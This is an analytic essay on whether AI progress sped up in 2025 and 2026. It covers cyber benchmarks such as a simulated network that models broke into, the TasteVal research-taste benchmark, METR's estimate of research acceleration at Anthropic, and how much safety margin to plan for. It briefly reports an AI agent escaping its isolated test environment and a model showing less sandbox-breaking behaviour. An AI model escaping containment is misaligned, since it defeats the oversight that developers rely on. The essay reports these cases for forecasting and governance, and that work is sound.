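Older models were already finding many software flaws. IAPS reports that AI was credited with single- or double-digit numbers of flaws through most of 2025, and that Opus 4.6 then found over 500 in open-source software when it came out in February 2026. The security startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than searching a large program for it, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Wiblin says that others might have been able to find a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, but didn't.

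The best counterexample is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was noticeably better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. The result could also be a form of saturation, because if curl had hardly any serious flaws left, even a far better model would have found hardly any.

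Firefox's security fixes give a rough idea of how much of the jump came from the model and how much from the software around it. Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. In February and March 2026, with Opus 4.6 and new search tools, they fixed about 65 a month. In April they fixed 423, and by Wiblin's figures the same tools running Mythos Preview found roughly 230 to 270 of those. He concludes that the tools and the model both made a large difference. That seems reasonable, but the figures don't include the number of searches, so part of the increase he attributes to the model may again be due to more spending.

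Mythos Preview's advantage in assessing suspected flaws is easier to defend. Epoch AI concludes that the model raises fewer false alarms and judges better how serious a flaw is. It can try to exploit a suspected flaw, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. This saves experts a lot of time, so it could change security work considerably even if the model is hardly better at finding flaws.

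### A straight line can still change things suddenly

Wiblin argues that the size of the jump matters less than people think. A steady trend can have sudden practical effects, and defenders have to respond to what AI can do and where it is heading, not to how far one model beat the last. He adds that if GPT-5.5 was just as good, that is more worrying, because it means such abilities spread faster. His argument is convincing for an organisation deciding how quickly to install security updates, but less helpful for predicting what AI will be able to do in a year, which depends on the trend.

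So far the effects on victims are hard to measure. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase. But Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, reports that British organisations notified the regulator of 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September, the most in any three months. Security firms blame extortion and AI. The two findings are compatible, since attacks may have increased only against organisations. The previous record dates from 2023, though, so reports can reach such levels without models like Mythos.

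### What later models show

The estimated pace of progress had already increased before Mythos Preview. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that cyber time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate, doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A model one doubling above the trend line is therefore 8 months ahead by the first estimate but only 4.7 months ahead by the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute later called them some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

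In May the institute could not say whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its time horizons are unlikely to settle the question, because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. A model that solves them all could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150.

Epoch AI's cyber index has more room for higher scores. Its October scores are 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September, are at 171. To compare these scores with the three readings of a high point, we need the old trend's monthly rise. The June review put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about four months apart, and their scores differ by 3 points, which implies a rise of 0.75 points a month. The general index has been rising by about 1.2 points a month. The table gives forecasts at both rates for September,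 five months after Mythos Preview.

| Reading of Mythos Preview | Forecast if the old pace was 0.75 | Forecast if the old pace was 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone outlier, later models back on the old trend | 163.5 | 162.6 |
| Level shift, old pace continues | 168.8 | 171.0 |
| Pace doubles | 172.5 | 177.0 |

The September models' actual score of 171 fairly clearly rules out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a lone outlier. Even if it had been only 3 months ahead of the trend, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, a return to trend would have put the September models at about 167. Two companies reached 171, so a single lucky training run is also an unlikely explanation. The lead over the old trend was roughly 7 to 10 months in September, so it had either stayed the same or grown a little. A level shift is the simplest explanation. The pace may also have increased somewhat, but the scores can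 be explained without that.

That verdict could still change. Epoch AI warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests, and the index may have changed between June and October. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, and the index is sensitive to how it treats perfect scores. The model scored 39% when OpenAI used a version of the test rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, so that version can still measure further progress.

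Anthropic's later models fit the same pattern. Claude Mythos 5, from June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it finished 36.7% of its attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it was better still at finding flaws. General ability was also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both score 169 on the general index, only 2 points below their cyber scores, and Epoch AI found that Claude Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models in November.

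The case for a faster pace rests mainly on results from a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed attempt, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mythos 5 did not complete the institute's hardest network either, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy. Its chief executive had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026)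 appeared the same day.

As in the ten-step example, a moderate gain in each skill can be enough to produce a jump as large as the one from no successes to 11 out of 11. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, supports this explanation. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on individual network attack tasks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. Success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular still called the overall change a sharp increase, and the scores may understate it because they can't go above 100%.

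The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

Time and cost can still show progress on a test that every new model passes. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break into Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, took 15.4 hours and $168. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the institute keeps publishing these figures, they could show whether the pace has changed.

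## A disputed change of pace: AI research ability since late 2025

The cybersecurity scores of 2026 fit a level shift. AI research, the work of training and improving AI models, is a better candidate for a slope change. In autumn 2026, two groups reported that AI's progress at this work had sped up sharply since late 2025. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research found this on *TasteVal*, their benchmark of experimental judgement, and METR found it in internal data from Anthropic. Critics pointed to data from other companies, whose AI agents still failed at many everyday research tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how fast a score rises with how high it is.

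### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal sets the problem in advance and measures the other two skills. Its eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. The aim of the published task is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, so that a small language model learns to predict good writing in nine languages. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally. A researcher has to decide how much junk to filter out and how often to repeat the Zulu text.

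The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes all the code, runs it on a single H100, a processor made for AI work, and reports the results. Every run used the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so a better score reflects better choices rather than better programming. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall. The model sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a second, hidden set. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, usually with six runs per task.

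The 24 human experts, whose best attempts form the baseline, worked under the same conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on their topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Splitting the work between two agents could have made the models perform worse, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 4.8 doing both jobs by itself. It did about as well as before.

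### Two measures from the same runs

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours to reach a score ÷ model's processor hours to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker run's final score. If a model needs 20 hours to reach what the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. If the expert needs 10 hours to reach what a model reached in 40, the model's multiplier is 0.25. For models far from human level, Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 as the reference instead of the expert, then convert the result to the expert scale through models that can be compared with both references.

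The performance multiplier ignores how long the work took:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) ÷ (expert's final score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. A model whose final result matches the expert's gets 1, and one that ends halfway between the naive solution and the expert gets 0.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn used a Chow scan, which tries every possible break date, to look for a break in each series. The compute multiplier had its clearest break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. It had doubled every 14.0 months before then and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). In 3,000 simulated series without a break, the scan almost never found one this strong (p < 0.001). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and had no significant break (p = 0.12).

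The best model, Claude Opus 5.5 from September 2026, has a compute multiplier of 2.30, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore matches the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier doubled three times in nine months. At the old pace this would have taken over 42 months, so AI gained 33 months on the trend. But only six frontier models came out before the break, so the old doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months, which would put the gain between 11 months and almost 13 years. The final scores of the same runs, on the scale that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, show no clear departure from the trend.

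### Why the measures disagree

Research has diminishing returns, so a large saving in time can go with a small gain in the final result. Suppose an expert's score is 0.70 after 10 hours, 0.85 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that improves along the same path at twice the speed reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.15 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its performance multiplier is only 1.15. A model four times as fast as the expert would end at 1.30. Each doubling of the compute multiplier adds 0.15:

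performance multiplier = 1 + 0.15 × log₂(compute multiplier)

This invented rule comes surprisingly close to most of the real results.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Performance the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
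| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

Opus 4.5 is a clear exception, but for the other models the two measures seem to reflect the same improvement on different scales. If so, final scores should also have started rising faster, and in absolute terms they did. The performance multiplier rose by 0.31 in the 26 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 0.012 a month. It rose by 0.44 in the nine months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, or 0.049 a month, about four times as fast.

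Jaffe and Sherburn tested the logarithm of the performance multiplier, so equal percentage gains count equally. On that scale, the same comparison gives a speed-up of only about 1.6 times, and 17 noisy results can't establish a change that small. The fourfold figure is rough too, because each of these slopes uses just two models and GPT-5.2's performance multiplier could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.98. But the claim that final scores show no acceleration holds only for one choice of scale, and even on that scale a p-value of 0.12 doesn't rule out a moderate change of pace.

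The compute multiplier is the right measure for a laboratory that wants to know how much sooner AI will finish its experiments. Replacing Opus 5.0 with Opus 5.5 would give the laboratory its results 1.8 times as fast. The laboratory can't use this multiplier to work out how many fewer processors it would need, because every TasteVal run used one processor and did one experiment at a time. The performance multiplier suits a customer who buys a project of fixed length and cares only about the result. The same replacement would hardly matter to this customer, since it raises the final score by 0.03.

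The choice of measure also affects the date at which models passed the experts. Opus 4.8 had already matched the experts on final score but was still behind them on compute. Opus 5.0 was the first model to pass them on compute, with a value above 1. With the standard tools, Opus 5.5 is the only model whose interval lies entirely above the expert baseline on both measures.

### Does the break hold up?

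A lone outlier can't explain the change in the compute multiplier, because successive models kept raising the record for nine months. The faster pace doesn't depend on a level shift either. GPT-5.2 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.5, released the month before, which could suggest such a shift, but when Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a line that could bend without jumping, the doubling time after the break was 2.5 months. Without the two newest models, it was 3.0 months, and 82% of resamples still contained a break. The exact date is less certain. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of resamples, though it fell at a nearby release in most of the others.

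General progress accounts for only part of the change. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before the break, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. Dividing these figures by the multiplier's doubling times shows that the index rose by 1.1 points a month before the break and 1.5 after it, about 1.4 times as fast. The remaining factor of 3.4 comes from the much larger gain in research speed that each point of general ability now brings.

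One possible reason is that newer models make better use of a long run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution after hour 30, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often stayed close to their first working solution and only adjusted its settings.

Newer models may also think longer between experiments, which doesn't count as processor time under TasteVal's rules. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly all reasoning models at their highest effort setting. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low effort and 1.29 at maximum effort, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. If newer models think longer at the highest setting than older ones did, part of the acceleration comes from spending more on tokens. That would still help a laboratory that is short of processors but can afford the tokens.

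Models have improved more slowly at a related skill, predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. A researcher who can do this well needs to run fewer experiments. The models' error has fallen gradually since 2023. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing that the score won't change and the lowest error possible given chance variation in the scores. At this pace, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

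The models also didn't win by inventing anything. None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either. Most of them combined known methods, and 8% modified one. Invention therefore doesn't explain the difference between people and AI on these tasks, but progress could slow if further gains require it.

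### Inside Anthropic

METR had unusual access to Anthropic's unreleased results. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period starts around the time of the 2024 break, so this acceleration would come on top of the earlier one.

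The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that headlines can easily omit. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The main published figure, a speed-up of 1.9 times with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, close to the speed-up in general ability implied by TasteVal. METR suggests that the figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

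Whether Anthropic's series shows a slope change or a level shift depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the more recent internal models rule that out. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't run those models, so the evidence against a single step is the hardest part of the series to check.

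Much of the other evidence is secret. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for anything beyond the index. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be decisive.

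METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR calls this share substantially uncertain and thinks that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The benchmark scores can't show how much of the acceleration AI caused, because they would rise in the same way if Anthropic had hired more researchers or bought more processors.

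These distinctions matter because Anthropic watches for the point at which AI doubles its pace of progress. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accordingly makes the weaker claim that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

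### Twelve minutes or two hours

METR's wider update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models from several companies and estimates that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's January estimate was 4.3 months, and its original series had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The falling estimates may not reflect continuous acceleration, because METR changed its task list in between, and the January revision alone had shortened the estimated doubling time by more than the drop from 4.3 to 3.6 months.

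The most pointed objection to these trends came a day later. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converted ECI scores into METR's units and found that the best models of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. At that success rate, OpenAI's agents completed tasks of only about 12 minutes, and Google's only about 9 minutes. The predicted length was 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

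Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The remaining gap is huge, and differences in elicitation or errors in the conversion are unlikely to explain all of it.

The horizons look especially short because they are measured at an 80% success rate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents also completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If three hours stands for that range, a METR-style curve through both results has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The curve is about as flat as the one METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. This is only a rough check, since the two OpenAI figures may not cover the same tasks. But it suggests that agents succeed less often on real work at every task length, and that the same agents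 can have a horizon of 12 minutes at 80% success and two hours at 50%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's agents as research interns that can handle well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. This too is compatible with a 12-minute horizon, because an agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task with human guidance may still fail one in five short tasks when it works alone.

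Some failures may also be poor evidence about ability. Naam addresses the reply that real work includes impossible tasks. Suppose a tenth of all tasks are impossible, perhaps because whoever assigned them left out necessary information. An agent then has to succeed at 89% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. On the curve above, that would shorten the 80% horizon by more than two-thirds but the 50% horizon by only about a third. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, as METR did in January, so benchmark data and data from real work would differ even for the same agent.

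Even so, the benchmark figures don't describe everyday work in a laboratory. An employer who read "26.7 hours at 80%" and gave agents three-day projects would be badly disappointed. Naam's evidence on the agents' level of ability is convincing, and it agrees with OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title as the September one, describes the agents' performance as uneven. In Udinmwen's examples, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

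The 33-fold gap between horizons on the benchmark and on real work doesn't by itself refute a claim about how fast horizons are growing. The gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would stay about 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have slightly more than doubled in those four months.

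The data cover only four months, and the tasks changed during that time. OpenAI's September report notes that its researchers had been giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and that the agents were succeeding more often. Tasks of the same length can become harder as people hand over work they used to do themselves, which would hold down the measured horizon while ability rises. To settle whether internal progress is slower, OpenAI would have to run its June and October agents on the same sample of real tasks.

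Naam's data also provide little evidence about Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. METR's estimate that the pace doubled at Anthropic and Naam's finding of slow growth at OpenAI could both be correct.

### Work that is hard to check

Most of the fast progress has been on tasks where a computer can quickly check how good an answer is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the spring, states that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that take days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. Examples include searching for security flaws and rebuilding an existing program without seeing its code. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

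The November update added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays some of the results from MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show only how well the models performed, not whether they were improving. The test designs could have been getting gradually better even though none was yet useful.

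TasteVal mostly tests work that is easy to check. Its tasks have clear scores that usually take less than ten minutes to compute, whereas researchers at an AI company often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. Even on these tasks, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was due to luck. The strongest human experts measured at the start how much scores varied by chance, and ignored gains smaller than that.

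Here is what each set of results contributes on level and on speed:

| Evidence | Level | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, compute | 2.3 times the expert baseline | Doubling time fell from 14.0 to 3.0 months |
| TasteVal, final score | 1.14 times the expert baseline | Doubling every 14.6 months, no significant break |
| METR on Anthropic | No comparison with experts | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
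| METR's time horizons | Hard to measure for the best models | Doubling about every 3.6 months |
| METR's judgement tasks | Below people | Too new for a trend |
| OpenAI's internal work | About 12 minutes at 80% success | Slower than forecasts, over four months |

The speed column supports a faster pace on well-specified research tasks since late 2025. A factor of 1.4 to 1.9 is reasonable for general ability, and the factor for research speed on TasteVal is larger but less certain. Hardly anyone has measured speed on work without a clear score.

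The only direct hint comes from TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model could not see its scores and did not know how they would be calculated. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. The human experts had been able to see their scores, so the messy-task figures understate how the models would compare with them under equal conditions. Hiding the scores roughly halved both multipliers but changed the ratio between them little, from 8 on the normal tasks to about 9.5 on the messy ones. With only two models and four tasks, this comparison could easily have missed a substantial difference in pace.

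## Using the answer in forecasts and governance timelines

People who have to prepare for a dangerous AI capability can't wait until researchers agree on whether progress has sped up. They have to decide when to start, which depends on how long their own preparations take as well as on the trend. Suppose a danger threshold on the invented test lies 10 points above today's best score, scores rise by 1 point a month, and a company needs 8 months to build safeguards for a model at that level. If it starts today:

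months to spare = (distance to the threshold ÷ pace) − response time = 10 ÷ 1 − 8 = 2

Now suppose the next release, in month 3, is 7 months ahead of trend, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. The new model scores 3 + 7 = 10 points above today's level, which is the threshold. The safeguards will be ready in month 8, five months late. If the company had used up its two spare months before starting work on the safeguards, they would be seven months late.

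A model with the dangerous capability exists from month 3, whether it is a lone outlier or the start of a level shift, and even if the next few releases score lower. The distinction matters only for thresholds further away.

### Near and distant thresholds

If the slope changes instead, with no jump but a pace that doubles to 2 points a month after month 3, the remaining 7 points take three and a half months. AI then reaches the threshold in month 6.5, and the safeguards are six weeks late instead of five months. A level shift always brings the date forward by the same number of months, while a doubled pace halves the remaining time. The table gives the month in which AI crosses each of three thresholds.

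| Distance to the threshold today | Steady progress | Level shift of 7 points in month 3 | Pace doubles after month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 17 points | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 points | 40 | 33 | 21.5 |

The level shift is the greater danger when a threshold is less than 17 points away, and the slope change is the greater danger when it is farther. A company about to release its next model should therefore worry most about jumps, while a legislature whose law takes effect in three years should worry most about the pace of progress.

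Waiting for a statistical test would not help the company. In the simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, detecting a doubling of the pace took two to three months. If the doubling starts after month 3, the alarm comes in month 5 or 6, at most six weeks before the crossing, and it may well be false. The company therefore has to start preparing for a near threshold based on the score itself, because a diagnosis of a jump or a faster pace comes in time only for later thresholds.

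### How large a margin

The company can choose in advance how far below the threshold to start:

margin = size of a possible jump + pace × (detection delay + response time)

The detection delay is the time between a model reaching the starting level and someone finding out. If the company tests every three months and takes a month to analyse the results, the delay can reach four months. With a 7-point jump, the margin is 7 + 1 × (4 + 8) = 19 points. In the example, AI is already within 10 points of the threshold, so work on the safeguards should have begun nine months ago.

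The jump size is the most uncertain input. Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 3 to 13 months, which would give margins of 15 to 25 points. If the pace might also double during the preparations, a 7-point jump requires a margin of 7 + 2 × 12 = 31 points. Building safeguards in half the time would reduce the 19-point margin to 15, and is the only improvement that doesn't depend on a forecast.

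A wide margin costs money too, because the company pays for safeguards it may not need for a long time. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a jump that would make the safeguards five months late. Starting five months earlier avoids one month of lateness on average, so it is worth doing if a month of lateness costs more than five times as much as a month of early preparation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives figures for estimating the harm from delayed protection against biological risks. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against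 misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, a five-month delay in these measures would add about 0.35 percentage points to the risk, or one chance in 280. These are guesses about an event with hardly any precedents, but they suggest that a society should accept many months of unnecessary preparation to avoid a few months without protection.

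### How forecasts have fared

Participants in the same study made the largest forecasting error in this field. Most expected that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

This error of more than five years probably came from a lack of test scores rather than a jump in ability. AI had passed the median individual virologist unnoticed in February 2024, so the forecasters had no series of scores to extend. Running a new test on old models would have helped them more than a better theory of how AI progresses.

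Forecasters who did have a trend made smaller errors, in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought very fast progress plausible that year, which might have brought a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 138 minutes, 1.8 doublings shorter, or about eight months of progress at that year's pace. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's without producing a very large jump.

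Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. But he noted that the data also fitted a one-time bump at o3's release followed by a pace closer to the historical average. He forecast a doubling every 170 days for the next two years, and lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. On TasteVal, the pace of improvement in AI research ability rose sharply only four months later.

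Even so, it is hard to tell when the forecast of a doubling every 170 days began to fail. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised task list, the forecast implies a horizon of about seven and a half hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon that month was 12 hours on the full list, well above the forecast, but just over seven hours without the public tasks, almost exactly as forecast. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is clearer evidence that he underestimated the pace of progress.

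Cotra's forecast went wrong faster. In mid-January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the pace might have increased, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

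She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally because its interval was so wide. She gave more weight to the fact that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and that agents had written programs, such as a web browser, that would take people weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. If the horizon did double every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would now be about 80 hours. That is far above her original 80th percentile, but METR's tasks are too short to confirm that figure.

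The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had a similar surprise with a much more detailed model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group published forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The group then inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report.

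However, the 1.7 is an estimate based on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. At the low end of METR's range for the total speed-up, AI's part would be only about 1.2, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it appears.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Several simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. Although the methods use overlapping evidence, their dates differ by more than a year, which is more than a 7-month jump would explain. A planner who used only one of these dates would ignore most of the uncertainty.

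Three of these four forecasts were too slow, but that isn't a fair estimate of how often forecasts are too slow, because people are more likely to write about a forecast that has failed badly than one that is still on course. The misses are still evidence against ranges as narrow as Cotra's, whose 20th and 80th percentiles were only 1.4 doublings apart, or five months of progress at METR's latest pace.

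### When to test

Rules can shorten the time it takes to detect a jump, though they can't prevent one. With a test every six months, the best score rises by 6 points between tests under steady progress, by 12 if the pace has doubled, and by 13 if the pace is unchanged but a 7-point jump occurs. A fixed interval that was safe when the legislator chose it can become too long, even if everyone complies.

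An alternative is to require a full evaluation whenever a measure that is easier to run, such as a general capability score, has risen by a set amount. If that amount is 3 points, full evaluations come every three months at the old pace and every six weeks at double the pace. But a single release that gains 10 points covers three of those increments, so the model may already be beyond the threshold at the first full evaluation.

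To catch that, a company has to test each model before anyone, including its own staff, uses it. According to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to go through an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before wider use inside the company. Such a requirement works for a jump of any size if the test measures the right thing and managers are willing to wait. It doesn't cover dangers that arise during training and testing. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its isolated test environment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

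The computing power used in training is a convenient trigger for rules because a company knows it in advance, but it has become a poor one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that many governments had based their rules on the assumption that ability comes from larger pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that required tests only above that figure would have missed them.

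Reporting duties shorten a different part of the delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At 1 point a month, the 12-day difference changes the margin by only 0.4 points. The interval between tests matters much more. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If those audits were the only tests and each took a month to analyse, the company in the example would need a margin of 28 points instead of 19.

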